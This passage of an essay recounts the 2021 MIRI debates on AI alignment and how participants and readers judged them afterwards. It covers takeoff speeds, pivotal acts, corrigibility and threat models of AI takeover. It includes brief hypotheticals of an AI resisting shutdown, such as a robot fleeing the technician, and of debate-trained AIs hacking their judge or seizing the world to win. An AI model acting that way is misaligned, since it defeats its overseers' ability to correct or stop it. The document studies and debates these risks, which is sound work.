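Most people who read a shorter version of these arguments relied on summaries that the speakers had not annotated line by line. In January 2022, Alexander (2022) retold the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky for his blog readers in *Practically-a-book review*. He built the essay around the difference between tool AI and agent AI, and kept the discussion of cats. He began with background that the transcript lacks. According to Astral Codex Ten (2022), AI safety had grown from the hobby of "a few weird transhumanists" into a respectable field, and Yudkowsky, one of those early transhumanists, believed that the field's clever solutions would fail.

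Alexander also kept Yudkowsky's comparison of his opponents to inventors of perpetual-motion machines, who respond to each refutation by making the design more complicated. A passage on Scene Wiki's *Eliezer*, an unofficial archive page, adds pulleys and a waterwheel to the machine. The same page has an extract from Alexander's essay on biological anchors that is directly relevant to the ideological Turing test. In Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue, the character OpenPhil has to explain how its model fits the history of AI, but Yudkowsky wrote only "Eliezer cannot predict what they will say here." He was honest about the gap, but he could not state his opponents' case there. Alexander supplied a guess at the missing argument.

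In April, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander combined exchanges from several posts and chats "as if it all happened at once". He found the live conversation "kind of disappointing" because both men were too well behaved, and gave it only a few paragraphs. The essay leaves out Christiano's successive estimates for AlphaGo and Shulman's neuron counts, so readers don't see people check a claim and change a number. They do get a continuous argument, with the quotations arranged so that each man answers the other.

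Much of the explanation is Alexander's own. To show how steady progress could look sudden, he imagined an AI whose IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but the step from 66 to 200 transforms society. He admitted that Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction confused him, and replaced it with reasoning he thought made more sense. He also wrote replies that Yudkowsky and Christiano might give. He usually marked these additions with phrases such as "I think", so a careful reader can separate them from the debate but can't tell whether either man would accept them.

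Alexander declared the winner to be "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". He based this on the forecasting site Metaculus, where users gave Christiano's prediction of a four-year doubling a 69% chance, about 4% lower than before the debate. These figures measure what forecasters believed and are weak evidence of which man had argued better. At least one point in the essay came from talking to a speaker. Alexander had not realised until he spoke to Christiano that Christiano, the leading defender of a gradual takeoff, still put the chance of a fast one at about a third.

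## How the participants judged the exchanges afterwards

Afterwards, none of the main speakers reported changing their mind about how hard alignment is or how fast AI will advance. Shah said he now understood Yudkowsky better, and the others gave different explanations for why they had not made more progress. Most of these comments come from the thread MIRI opened on LessWrong in March 2022, about six months after the first session.

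### What each speaker concluded

Yudkowsky gave the earliest verdict in a note dated 6 November 2021, at the top of his opening log with Ngo. He suggested that both men should have started by stating their positions, and said he thought he had often answered Ngo's questions later on, though not always in the first part of the log. The note is about the format, and Yudkowsky did not say whether either man had learned anything.

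A LessWrong user called Vaniver quoted Ngo's verdict at the top of the March thread. Ngo did not find Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he did not think they were compelling enough to support as much as Yudkowsky based on them. He thought the two sides' different attitudes to high-level abstractions had limited what they could achieve by arguing about AI itself, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, and he expected further debate to run into the same problem. He recommended trying to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to rederive his conclusions and explain them in new ways, which might lead to clearer cruxes.

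Rederiving Yudkowsky's conclusion requires more than passing an ideological Turing test, which someone can do by learning an opponent's answers. A person has to reach the conclusion from the premises unaided, and if nobody but Yudkowsky could do so, that would be a reason to doubt the derivation. But this leaves most of the work to the sceptics, who would have to find the explanation that Yudkowsky had said he could not give.

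A reader asked what the discussions had been for. The reader thought that nearly everyone involved already put the chance of catastrophe above 5%, and that this was reason enough to work together on safety. Shah replied that he wanted new models of how AI works, which he could use to judge which safety proposals might succeed. Agreeing on a probability had not been one of his goals, though it might help a foundation choose between causes. He said that coming to believe a new model would probably matter more than the rest of a year's work. Believing Yudkowsky's model would change his research completely because, as he understood it, the model implies that his research is useless.

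Christiano had not really expected to come away believing such a model. He had expected to learn at least a few new things, but could not easily give examples because he is bad at noticing changes in his own views. He was confident, however, that he would now do significantly better at an ideological Turing test on Yudkowsky. Soares had called his 7 November attempt passable, which gives this some independent support. A transcript may be better evidence than Christiano's memory of whether he changed his mind. For instance, the log preserved each number when he revised his estimate of how far AlphaGo had run ahead of the trend.

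Elsewhere in the thread, Shah gave his own hopeful story, in which researchers find a cheap way to align AI systems, almost everyone adopts it, and regulation covers the rest. He expected Yudkowsky to reply that this would count as a pivotal act, achieved through "magical low-cost alignment" that nobody will find in time. With Yudkowsky, he therefore argues about whether such a method is possible, not about the term "pivotal act".

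Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky differed moderately in how they think and greatly in how they communicate. He attributed the difference in communication partly to different skills, tastes and ideas about the standards a discussion should meet. He was somewhat sceptical of Yudkowsky's way of thinking about the future and felt that Yudkowsky was overselling it, which had drawn him into the debate.

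A good interpreter could have closed much of the gap if Christiano was right, but even the clearest prose would not have closed it if Ngo was. Shah thought the disagreement was about the subject itself, and that how intelligence works mattered much more than how sensibly governments and companies behave. His estimate of the danger depended particularly on one unknown, how strong human oversight has to be before a trained system does what its overseers intended. Experiments could at least begin to measure that, whereas it is hard to see how anyone would measure an attitude to abstraction.

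Bensinger loved the conversations but did not plan to summarise them himself. He preferred in-depth summaries of parts of them to shallow summaries of the whole. He hoped writers would include their own objections and say which of their changes of mind were small and which were large.

### Mainlines and spreads of possibilities

Vaniver quoted Ngo and asked about a difference in style. Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one coherent picture of the world, while other people often said things that were merely not absurd. Vaniver's example was an exchange in which Ngo seemed to answer a pessimistic claim with an overly optimistic one for balance, without saying what he expected. The complaint fits Ngo and Yudkowsky's argument about Covid-19 on 14 September, when Ngo explained that he was not predicting what he had just suggested. Speakers avoid this confusion if they always say what they most expect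 to happen.

Christiano and Shah denied that they lacked a complete picture. Christiano said he has a broad spread of possible worlds in mind and answers with probabilities. He felt he could answer many more questions this way than Yudkowsky, who sometimes said only that the future is hard to predict. Christiano compared his thinking to drawing random samples. He imagines several futures, and if he notices an inconsistency, he starts again with new ones.

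When Shah called an event "not absurd", he meant that it happened in a fair share of the futures he considered possible. He was happy to have a mainline when one outcome was nearly certain, such as rain making the pavement wet, but he saw no reason to expect one for something as uncertain as the future of AI. An ideal reasoner keeps many hypotheses and adjusts their weights as evidence comes in, and talking about a mainline sounded to him like keeping only one hypothesis.

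Soares replied that he was worried about a shortcut people use when they have several futures in mind, and that nobody was objecting to the several futures themselves. Nobody can picture every number, so a person might note that some numbers are even and some are odd, reason about those properties instead, and end up claiming to imagine a number that is both. Pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd does not support the claim, which requires one number with both properties. Similarly, someone might hope for an AI that is powerful enough to stop every dangerous project and simple enough for people to check all its work. Each property is easy to imagine on its own. Soares wanted optimists to describe at least one future with every property they were counting on, and he thought that almost nobody visibly tried.

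One answer in the thread that MIRI hosted shows why he was worried. A reader had asked what happens when an alignment method that works on weaker systems fails on stronger ones. The writer of the answer gave a 65% chance that the resulting AI would keep none of the intended values, 30% that it would keep a lot of them but something would still go wrong, and 5% that it would keep some. The writer admitted having no story for how the 5% outcome would happen, and had included it mostly in case their model was wrong. Leaving room for error like this is sensible, but nobody can check a future for contradictions if it has no details.

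Wentworth argued that a mainline can be useful even if it is unlikely to come true. He treated it like a single example that meets all the conditions set for a system. Finding such an example shows that the conditions do not contradict each other, and often shows what they leave open. Vaniver compared a mainline to a start-up's plan, which is worth making although events will almost certainly depart from it. Shah pointed out that he had answered Yudkowsky's requests for concrete examples. He agreed that the technique was very useful but would not have called it "mainline prediction", so much of the disagreement up to this point had been about the term.

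Ngo also argued that other people's views look equally patchy to someone who knows a subject better than they do and to someone who is overconfident about it, so Vaniver's impression of Yudkowsky could not show which was true of him. Ngo added that the roles seemed to reverse when Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast the next decade of machine learning, and Vaniver agreed that Christiano was more willing to be specific there.

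Ngo also recalled an earlier argument about whether political forecasts should resemble sentences from a history book. He had objected that the books Yudkowsky had in mind would also leave out "and then we survived the cold war". Since the world did survive the cold war, this is a problem for judging forecasts by how well they fit a familiar kind of story.

Soares asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for a detailed story in which things go well. Shah offered a document he had written in one sitting a couple of years earlier. It told a concrete story, but mostly about the period before AI systems could kill everyone, rather than the part of the future that worried Soares most. A reader objected that tools for looking inside an AI might reveal a plan to kill people but not how to fix the AI. Shah agreed that his document did not address this.

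### Whether loose reasoning favours optimists

The argument then turned to Yudkowsky's claim, made to Shah in the last log, that any consistent story about how an AI works inside will be less hopeful than the forecast people get by "freely combining surface desiderata", which means listing the properties they would like it to have. Vaniver had once made this kind of mistake about Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no way of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Vaniver had not believed the theorem until trying and failing to write out a complete voting rule.

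Shah accepted Yudkowsky's abstract point but thought it was very weak. Someone who combined all the most hopeful properties would put the chance of disaster near zero, and Shah's own estimate was already far higher. He also denied that loose reasoning errs in a predictable direction, using arithmetic to show why.

Suppose that someone does not know how two properties are related and multiplies their probabilities. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so this person gives a random number a ½ × ½ = 25% chance of being both, when the true chance is zero. A quarter of whole numbers are divisible by four, so the same method gives a ½ × ¼ = 12.5% chance that a number is both even and divisible by four. The true chance is 25%, because every number divisible by four is even. Multiplying overestimates the chance of both properties when they conflict and underestimates it when they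 go together.

Shah granted that the error does favour optimists if they try many plans and treat each as an independent chance of success. If ten alignment schemes each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten depended on the same feature of the world, and that feature had a 10% chance of being real, the chance would be at most 10%. Shah said he did not reason in this way. Vaniver thought the question was still about a search, because people looking for a solution may underestimate a problem if they imagine solutions whose parts do not fit together.

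Each then gave an example from engineering. Vaniver had read an analysis of plans to grow meat in tanks. The plans seemed to count on the benefits of both larger and smaller tanks at once. Shah chose OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the team video game Dota. People had thought it would need long-term planning, teamwork, an understanding of cause and effect and several other abilities, and that a single algorithm was very unlikely to have them all. But a standard training method was enough, with some adjustments to the rewards and the training conditions.

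Shah's arithmetic disproves the claim that loose reasoning always favours optimists. Whether loose reasoning makes people too optimistic or too pessimistic about alignment depends on whether the properties they want from an AI help or obstruct each other. Soares's September light-beam argument implied that power and corrigibility obstruct each other. The dispute about how to reason therefore depended on the original dispute about AI, and nobody could settle it by choosing a better forecasting method.

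Vaniver also worried that people kept inventing alignment schemes and leaving Yudkowsky to find the holes. Shah objected that he tries to break his own proposals, disagrees with Yudkowsky's diagnoses of their problems, and usually does not ask for them because he does not expect the answers to be useful to him. He expected that the same was true of Christiano and Ngo. In the same thread, Shah also said that he had become much better at stating Yudkowsky's views.

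### From dialogue to lists

In June 2022 Yudkowsky tried a different format in *AGI Ruin*, giving his reasons for expecting disaster as what he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants" after failing several times to write a well-organised version. He explained that readers have different ideas about why AGI might be survivable, and some are loudly upset if he does not deal with their objection first. He had described his audience in much the same way in November 2021, when he asked people not to identify a main argument in the opening log. A conversation should suit such an audience, because the speaker can begin with whatever the other person doubts. But it can take weeks and answers one person at a time, whereas readers of a list can each look for their own doubt.

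Yudkowsky reuses material from the conversations in several entries. He again uses the destruction of all GPUs to show how powerful a pivotal act must be, brings back the red and blue cars, and replaces his very safe rock with a sponge. These short versions are easier to find and quote, but they leave out qualifications he had made to Ngo. He had granted that a driver helpless in a blue car was possible in principle, but in the list he writes that "you can't build" such a system. Readers have to remember his explanation in the preamble that he is not calling anything impossible in principle.

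The opposing proposals in the list are also weaker. Its example of a plan too weak to save the world is setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to provide scientifically literate arguments, which is much easier to dismiss than the two milder pivotal acts Ngo had proposed.

In the preamble, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Shah had complained the previous November about the leap from safety not being guaranteed to death being nearly certain. Yudkowsky was not demanding a guarantee, but he still had to show that people would fail to meet even this low standard.

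Christiano answered that month with his own list, which separated his agreements with Yudkowsky from his disagreements. In March, one reader of the logs had wished for an account of the fundamental things the two sides had in common, which the participants had seldom stopped to collect during the live debate. But neither man could interrupt the other's list to ask what a word meant. In the live chat, Ngo and Yudkowsky had needed only a few minutes to discover that they were using "miracle" in different senses.

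Later public assessments are scarce. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) interviewed Ngo at the end of March 2022, partly about his conversations with Yudkowsky. *AI views and disagreements AMA* did not list Cotra among the five speakers for the March session, and she does not appear to have published a verdict on the series. Between June 2022 and the end of 2026, Soares, Bensinger, Shah and Christiano do not appear to have published any further assessment of how well the conversations worked.

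## What newcomers and other readers said they learned

Readers described what they got from the logs mostly in comment threads, and no survey of newcomers appears to exist. The largest collection of comments is in the question thread that MIRI opened in March 2022. Most of the people who wrote there already knew the field's vocabulary, and anyone who had given up during the first log had little reason to take part. The invitation, *AI views and disagreements AMA*, also welcomed people who had not read the whole sequence. One blogger who visited the thread and wrote about it in *What is AI alignment about?* (3 March 2022) was sceptical that human-level AI would ever arrive and followed such discussions only occasionally. Comments like these are evidence of how a reader might benefit, but we can't use them to estimate how many did.

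Some of the praise was too general to be informative. Raemon, who picked the thread for LessWrong's curated list, found the whole series "quite valuable" but did not say what for. Another reader liked seeing people argue in public about things they normally discuss in private, because everyone could then improve their own thinking. The more useful comments came from people who said what they did or didn't understand.

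### A clearer view of the disagreement

An anonymous reader in the thread was "still very vague" about Yudkowsky's main reply to Ngo. The reader understood that saving the world takes a powerful search, and that such a search is dangerous by default, but could not see why alignment research had to involve one. Part of the problem is getting an AI to adopt the goal that its training rewards. That part looked like mathematics to the reader, who thought that if people could state it as a theorem, a harmless theorem prover might be able to prove it.

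Yudkowsky had granted Ngo on the first day that a theorem prover would be worth building if it could save the world. He told the anonymous reader much the same, but added that "this isn't how anything works, alas". The reader, still confused, asked whether the problem was that people could not state the theorem, that the proof would not help much, or that searching for it might itself be dangerous. Yudkowsky picked the first, asking how anyone would state a theorem that an AGI would put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the world. He said that whoever managed it would have done "250% of the work required to align an AGI".

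In a longer answer, Soares treated the AI as a function that takes in a description of what each action leads to and returns an action. One could demand that it always choose the best action, but mathematicians already have such a function, argmax, and having it does not help. The reader concluded that much of the work is in connecting actions to the value of their results, and that the original line of thought had not been productive. The narrower idea that remained was that a proof might yield an AI that definitely puts two strawberries on a plate, "almost certainly while destroying the world".

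This comment documents a reader's progress more fully than any other in the thread, and most of that progress came after the reader had read the logs. From the logs, the reader got Yudkowsky's conclusion but was missing one of the steps that led to it. The reader found that step by offering guesses that the speakers could confirm or reject, which isn't possible with a finished transcript.

Other readers used the thread to get answers they could compare. Yudkowsky had talked in the logs about a textbook from the future that explains how to build a superintelligence. Ben Pace asked where the book would put today's machine learning and logical induction, MIRI's theory of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. Christiano guessed that half the book would be better versions of things people already knew, with little about logical induction outside specialised discussions.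 Shah expected the whole book to be about finding good programs through a large search, and left logical induction out. Ngo put most current machine learning in the applied part, after a theoretical part on how neural networks work inside, and gave logical induction a sidebar. The three gave noticeably different pictures of what researchers still have to discover, though readers might have grouped them together as the optimists.

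BrownHairedEevee, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether AGI is more dangerous than an engineered pandemic. Soares replied that companies were pouring billions of dollars into AGI, while nobody was spending on that scale to build a virus that kills everyone. BrownHairedEevee came to suspect that AGI was more dangerous, "but not by quite as much as your argument implies", because some armies might be working on biological weapons in secret. This was a response to one comment by Soares, so it is little evidence of how the logs affected readers.

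A few readers made study aids. Daniel Kokotajlo linked to a heavily condensed summary of the takeoff debate, which also drew on earlier arguments by Hanson and others. Issa Rice's wiki has a page on the MIRI conversations with columns for summaries of each log and for Rice's own thoughts, close to what Bensinger had hoped readers would write. In summarizing the 14 September log, Rice separates the points about AI from those about how to reason, and describes the dispute as being over whether recursive self-improvement and consequentialism are useful abstractions for the real world or are messier to apply than Yudkowsky believes. Barnett, who released the podcast edition in 2025, asked listeners to remember that the conversations were from 2021.

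### Learning to be concrete

Giving examples was the habit that readers most visibly tried to copy. In the last log, Yudkowsky called himself one of the last people from a lineage that knew how to say anything concrete. In the comments on that log, the LessWrong user TurnTrout, who was not a newcomer and had written about corrigibility, admitted to having noticed their own weakness at being concrete before and asked how to get better.

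One commenter described an exercise he had given to Aysajan, an apprentice, about two months earlier. The learner reads the abstract and opening of a technical paper, pausing after every sentence, or more often if the sentences are long, to sketch a typical example of what the passage seems to describe. A learner who can't think of an example knows which sentence to reread. For the sentence "Agents that maximise reward may resist correction", the learner might sketch a warehouse robot that earns a point for each parcel and drives away from the technician who has come to switch it off.

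Early on, Aysajan reported understanding difficult papers much better and having more independent thoughts while reading. The mentor did not know whether the exercise would work for anyone else. The account is second-hand and covers only one learner, who practised on papers rather than the logs. But anyone can test the exercise in an afternoon, and it suits the logs well because their speakers discuss "deep patterns" and "consequentialism" for pages.

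Another commenter remembered that Yudkowsky taught a class called "Be specific!" in about May 2012 at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. The commenter later ran the class a few times, but could not remember why the nonprofit then dropped it. If Yudkowsky could teach the skill in a classroom ten years earlier, it is less rare than his remark suggests, although nobody in the comments reported what the students had gained.

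Other suggestions included estimating quantities with actual numbers and debugging complicated software. A programmer with a vague theory of a fault makes no progress and eventually has to come up with a specific one. The person who suggested debugging was unsure how much it trains people to think concretely, since those who can't may just give up on it.

In the March thread, the user habryka quoted Feynman on how he followed mathematicians' explanations. As they listed the conditions of a theorem, he imagined an object that met them, starting with a ball that changed colour and grew hair as they added more. When they stated the theorem, he checked whether it was true of his hairy green ball. A single example like this can refute a general claim but cannot prove it.

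Donald Hobson tried to describe a pivotal act concretely. He was surprised by the implication in the logs that only a dangerous superintelligence could produce molecular machines. He imagined an AI trained solely to predict how arrangements of atoms behave. Engineers would drag atoms around on a screen, and the software would adjust the design to make a motor more efficient or a logic gate smaller. Such a system would have almost no information about humans, and so little it could use to manipulate them.

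VojtaKovarik replied that people already had some blueprints for tiny machines and that the hard part was assembling them. He expected more such gaps to appear if Hobson wrote the plan out in detail. Another reader, Gram Stone, asked how Hobson would save anyone with the machines once he had them. Yudkowsky had predicted that safe examples would be too weak, and this one ran into that sort of trouble. But VojtaKovarik also did not understand why human intelligence and a narrow AI could not achieve a pivotal act together. He suggested that many more people try the exercise and report what they found, and Bensinger agreed.

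A reader called Signer asked about a related habit in the logs, lowering one's hopes at once because any further detail would lower them anyway. Bensinger explained it with the example of a household chore. Someone thinking abstractly expects one of their siblings to take out the rubbish. Then they remember that Alice is staying with a friend, Bob never does it and Carol is busy with a school project. If the chances are 5% for Alice, 1% for Bob and 10% for Carol, the chance that at least one of them does it is at most 16%, however likely it had seemed before.

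Signer answered that the problem is "constraining the space of options". A visiting cousin might take out the rubbish, which would make the 16% wrong. The arithmetic is sound and easy to learn. Another reader, lhc, had drafted a post about it a month earlier and now published it. But Yudkowsky and his opponents disagree about whether he has considered all the ways AI could turn out well, and readers cannot settle that with arithmetic.

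Some readers also practised judging an argument separately from its conclusion. In the comments on the first log, a reader who thought Yudkowsky was basically right objected to his remark about books of regulations. Yudkowsky had used the clumsiness of these books as evidence that minds do not naturally run on rules, and Ngo had conceded the point. The reader thought such books work surprisingly well, which might suggest that humans do have some innate tendency to follow rules. Yudkowsky replied that humans need not be perfect consequentialists for consequentialism to be what makes their plans work. The reader still agreed with his overall position but found the example unconvincing. Readers had time to find the defence that Ngo, who had to answer within minutes, had missed.

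### Steven Byrnes and corrigibility

Steven Byrnes wrote the essay *Consequentialism & Corrigibility* soon after the first debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, partly in response to it. Soares had argued in his notes that a plan strong enough to steer history will also overcome people's attempts to correct it. Byrnes questioned whether a capable AI must care only about where history ends up.

Byrnes distinguished preferences about the state of the world after a course of action from preferences that can also depend on what happens along the way. An AI that wants humans to end up in control could seize power, arrange things to its liking and hand power back, and still get what it wanted. That plan would fail for an AI that wants humans to *remain* in control, because seizing power would already violate its preference. He sketched an AI that combines the second kind of preference with an ordinary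 goal, such as making paperclips.

In March Byrnes asked whether anyone thought the approach was fundamentally doomed, rather than dependent on hard problems that people might still solve. A reader called awenonian asked how the AI would combine its preferences for paperclips and for human control. A plan that earned three stars for paperclips and five for human control would average four, and so would a plan with the scores reversed, but awenonian much preferred the first. Byrnes answered that the AI might also need a minimum score for human control. If the minimum were four stars, it would reject the second plan however high its paperclip score. He left the exact rule as one of many open questions.

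The main objection from awenonian was that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI care about any chosen concept, and that this is most of the problem. Byrnes did not claim to have solved it. He thought people would have to learn how to shape an AI's motivation whatever they wanted it to care about. He therefore left the main difficulty unsolved, as it was in the logs, but he did answer the narrower claim that a strong planner must resist correction, by isolating one premise from the long debate and sketching a proposal that works only if that premise is false.

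After reading the newer logs, dxu was no longer sure what "corrigibility" meant, and asked Byrnes what behaviour he would expect to see. Pace understood that a corrigible paperclip maximiser still makes paperclips but does not stop anyone from turning it off. Algon listed several rival definitions, including one on which an AI obeys only while it is unsure of its own goals. Shah and Soares had difficulty with the same difference in the last log, so dxu's doubt reflected a real disagreement in the field.

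Byrnes took his reasoning further in the comments under that log, where he and Shah discussed *debate*, a proposed training method in which AIs argue against each other before a judge. Byrnes first suggested that debaters who were really trying to win would think of hacking the judge, while debaters who were not trying would be too weak to matter. Shah pointed out that humans are very capable without trying to win in that extreme sense. Byrnes admitted that he had offered a false choice, since an AI might try to win while keeping to the spirit of the rules.

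Byrnes still put the chance that the simplest version of debate would produce a destructive AI above 50%. He argued that the training rewards winning and leaves the AI indifferent to taking over the world, much as people don't care whether the pebbles on a pavement lie an even number of centimetres apart. The AI would therefore take over if doing so helped it win. Shah found 50% plausible, put his own unstable estimate at perhaps 30%, and thought they did not disagree much. He had spent much of the log asking what justified near-certainty of disaster. Byrnes gave him a lower estimate for a particular method and explained it, partly by withdrawing his first argument when Shah found a flaw in it.

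### Discouragement and changes of plan

The person in the thread who was most clearly a newcomer had just finished a mathematics degree and was starting a PhD in computer science. The student expected to need a few years to gain the technical skills for alignment, and asked Yudkowsky how someone in that position could still make a difference. Yudkowsky replied, "It's not clear to me what makes a difference at this point." Another user posted a sad face, and one called hath asked whether he could at least advise people on what to do in the 10% of possible worlds that were not doomed.

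Other speakers were more encouraging in the same thread. Matt Putz asked what fraction of people could do useful alignment work. Shah thought most people who could get into a machine learning PhD programme at any university would be worth funding, if they were motivated and had a good mentor. Mentors were scarce, so many would miss out. Christiano expected the field to eventually have room for many people, as other sciences do. Bensinger recommended posting research ideas on LessWrong and pointed engineers to Redwood Research, which was hiring. The new student might well have met Shah's standard. A newcomer who read only Yudkowsky's reply might have mistaken his view of the field's prospects for the view of everyone who took part.

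Putz framed the question around a newcomer who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. There is little sign that teachers assigned the logs. The one person in the thread who mentioned leading discussions for people entering the field had finished reading all the logs a few hours earlier and was still digesting them.

That reader reported "an intense initial distrust of any alignment research agenda" and doubted their own ability to find the flaws in anyone's proposal. In the full comment on MIRI's thread, the reader attributed the distrust to years of reading about alignment. The logs were also frustrating, particularly when experts turned out to have been using "corrigibility" in different senses. The reader felt a strong urge to build a reference site that would explain everything, and already made a point of telling discussion groups how unsettled many posts were. At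 the end of the comment, the reader expressed thanks for the series and resolved, out of growing desperation, to try harder, publish more and ask more questions.

A more experienced reader, who described the largest change of plan, reviewed the opening log on LessWrong more than a year after it appeared and called it perhaps the best of the dialogues. The reviewer thought Yudkowsky and Soares had made important arguments that seemed obvious once stated. But the reviewer thought the field could not act on them, because many people's jobs and funding depend on the arguments being false, and because those who accept them have no shared plan to organise around and so do not form a group that could defend them.

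The reviewer had spent about two years investing in organisations whose plans depended on the problem being easier, and now thought this had mostly made the world worse. The reviewer considered it one of the biggest mistakes of their life and thought that engaging more closely with the dialogues would have prevented it. When someone pointed out that the log had not existed two years earlier, the reviewer recalled helping Bensinger edit an early version 18 to 20 months before, though many of the plans had already been in motion by then.

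This is strong testimony to the importance of the arguments but weaker testimony to the transcript's effect on readers, because the reviewer had worked on the text itself and had not changed course at the time. The claim that closer reading would have made the difference is a guess. Another reader replied under the review with the opposite conclusion, that Yudkowsky had been quite wrong, because GPT models had shown that a system can be fairly intelligent without being an agent. This reader still worried that companies would hand over control, because agents work faster than tools that wait for human decisions.

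The reviewer wished the logs had left readers feeling freer to take their conclusions seriously, and asked for dialogues that start from those conclusions and work out what to do next. Yudkowsky might talk to Soares, for instance, or to Wentworth, who also thought the problem was hard. In one follow-up to the series, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Alexander brought his own list of questions after Yudkowsky admitted that he and the others had been "very much winging it" until then. Two of the main topics were how hard it is to give an AGI the right goals and when AI systems behave as consequentialists, which Ngo and Shah had already spent days asking Yudkowsky about.

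## Why many readers found the transcripts frustrating and hard to follow

Issa Rice, who took notes on two of the logs for a wiki page about the MIRI conversations, found the 14 September discussion "frustrating to read" and disliked how Ngo had written his argument of 25 September. Rice's criticisms were more specific than most of the praise for the series. Yudkowsky's admission that the speakers had been winging it would not have surprised Rice.

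### Questions without positions

Rice thought that on 14 September the speakers spent too long debating how people should reason and not long enough on AI, as they noted themselves. Ngo also kept most of his opinions to himself, so Rice could not tell why he asked one question rather than another, and the conversation felt "jerky". It moved between five main subjects: whether recursive self-improvement and consequentialism are useful ideas, what Yudkowsky had got wrong in 2008, whether utility is a sound concept, how well governments would cope, and whether AI would bring years of rapid economic growth before it became dangerous. Rice learned that Yudkowsky thought such a period of growth unlikely, though Yudkowsky knew of no single principle against it. Much of Ngo's hope seemed to depend on that growth, but Rice could not find where Ngo said what he expected.

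In the first twenty minutes of that session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether the mistake in Yudkowsky's 2008 argument was using a bad abstraction or addressing the wrong subject. Ngo wrote briefly that the difference seemed "mainly semantic" to him and asked whether Yudkowsky disagreed. They settled the point soon afterwards, but a reader who wanted to know whether AI is dangerous had not yet learned anything about that question.

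Vaniver suggested a general explanation in the thread that MIRI opened in March 2022. Philosophy trains people to distinguish the views they are considering from the ones they believe, and to test each statement against every view. This habit helps people who have wrongly rejected a view, because they keep collecting evidence about it. But when Bob says something to Alice, she may answer as Carol would, and Bob ends up arguing with someone who isn't there. Shah replied that he had always stated his own beliefs in the logs and tried to represent the whole debate mainly when writing his newsletter.

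In Ngo's defence, he was trying to find out what Yudkowsky thought, and an interviewer who keeps stating his own views gets fewer answers. Readers had the opposite complaint about Yudkowsky. One quoted Ngo's early question about whether something was a crux and pointed out that Yudkowsky could have answered yes or no.

Rice had trouble following Ngo's written case, even though Ngo meant it to set out his own beliefs. Rice expected a clear argument for optimism but found "a meandering sequence of points" and had to reread the document several times. Ngo begins by observing that AIs have solved several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less generality than people had expected. Rice had to work out how points like this one supported optimism.

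In Rice's reconstruction, AGI is hard to build because it has to learn open-ended tasks, either from slow feedback in the real world or in artificial environments that are difficult to make rich enough. This delays AGI while narrower systems keep improving, and some go wrong in ways that convince governments of the danger. The United States and China then stop AI progress everywhere outside their own joint project. Ngo thought this would take about as much competence as banning chemical and biological weapons. With the steps in this order, a sceptic can challenge them one at a time. But Rice put a question mark against the last step and was still not sure of having understood Ngo.

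### Length and order

finm (2021), in *Two Podcast Opportunities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that the conversations came to about 14 hours of content. finm expected that a lot of people would love to read them but had no time to "trawl through that much text". Another reader took an hour to absorb just the first ninety minutes of 5 September, though this reader admired how quickly the two men could go back and forth without losing the thread.

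In April 2022 a LessWrong commenter complained that isolated remarks by Yudkowsky were alarming people because the full posts were so long and complicated. The commenter added that even Alexander had summarised only one of them. Alexander had in fact summarised two by then, and MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) had mentioned the second. Bensinger replied that MIRI had to choose between saying more, which might clarify something, and saying less, which would be easier to read. He thought it better to share too much and rely on later discussion and summaries. That approach depends on somebody writing the summaries, and Bensinger had described his own, on MIRI's index page, as "extremely cursory".

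The order of the logs made their length harder to manage. MIRI arranged them mostly by date, so a reader interested in one subject cannot read them as a single block. The second log opens with Yudkowsky proposing to take up Ngo's "sense that I'm wrong about recursive self-improvement and consequentialism in a related way", which Ngo had expressed at the end of the previous session. The October log requires even more background. It opens with Ngo asking how far GPT-3 is evidence for "Paul's view", so anyone who has followed only the debate on alignment must first read Christiano's debate on the speed of progress. Yudkowsky replies that it is some evidence for "the Dario viewpoint", presumably that of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who is not one of the speakers.

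Keeping the transcripts in chronological order lets readers see what each speaker had already heard when he answered. Sorting them by subject would also have meant splitting up sessions, and MIRI wanted the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw". But an index by subject would have helped readers without changing the logs.

### Terms that nobody explained

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the first log asked what "consequentialist" meant. Another commenter defined it and traced Yudkowsky's use of the word to a 2007 essay. A different reader asked why aligning the tiny machines that melt GPUs would be so much harder than building self-driving cars. Someone replied that what has to be aligned is the AI that builds the machines. The reader accepted this, then asked whether people could check the designs in simulations and isolated laboratories.

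Both misunderstandings took a sentence to clear up, so a page of definitions would have spared many readers the confusion. The speakers had less reason to provide one, since they were talking to each other and already shared most of the vocabulary.

Some terms caused more lasting difficulty. Yudkowsky had said that consequentialists funnel history towards particular outcomes, and a reader asked what they were funnelling. The reader argued that reality happens in only one way, so the other possibilities exist only in somebody's mind, and asked whether they were the ones an observer could imagine or the ones the consequentialist itself considered. Yudkowsky asked the reader to forget about consequentialists, as the reader had defined them, and to think about "powerful outcome pumps", devices that bring about an outcome by whatever means. He wanted people to understand the work before they studied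 the engines that do it. That is a sensible order for teaching, but the logs reverse it. Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing consequentialist goals on 5 September, three days before the time machine that illustrates an outcome pump appears.

John Wentworth, who liked Yudkowsky's way of thinking, noticed a more basic problem. Yudkowsky repeatedly told Ngo that Ngo could not see a certain concept and that he did not know how to show it to him. Wentworth called this "an extremely frustrating thing to be told repeatedly". Wentworth said he had no quick way to convey the concept either, and recommended exercises and some courses in physics and economics.

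### Threads that ended without a result

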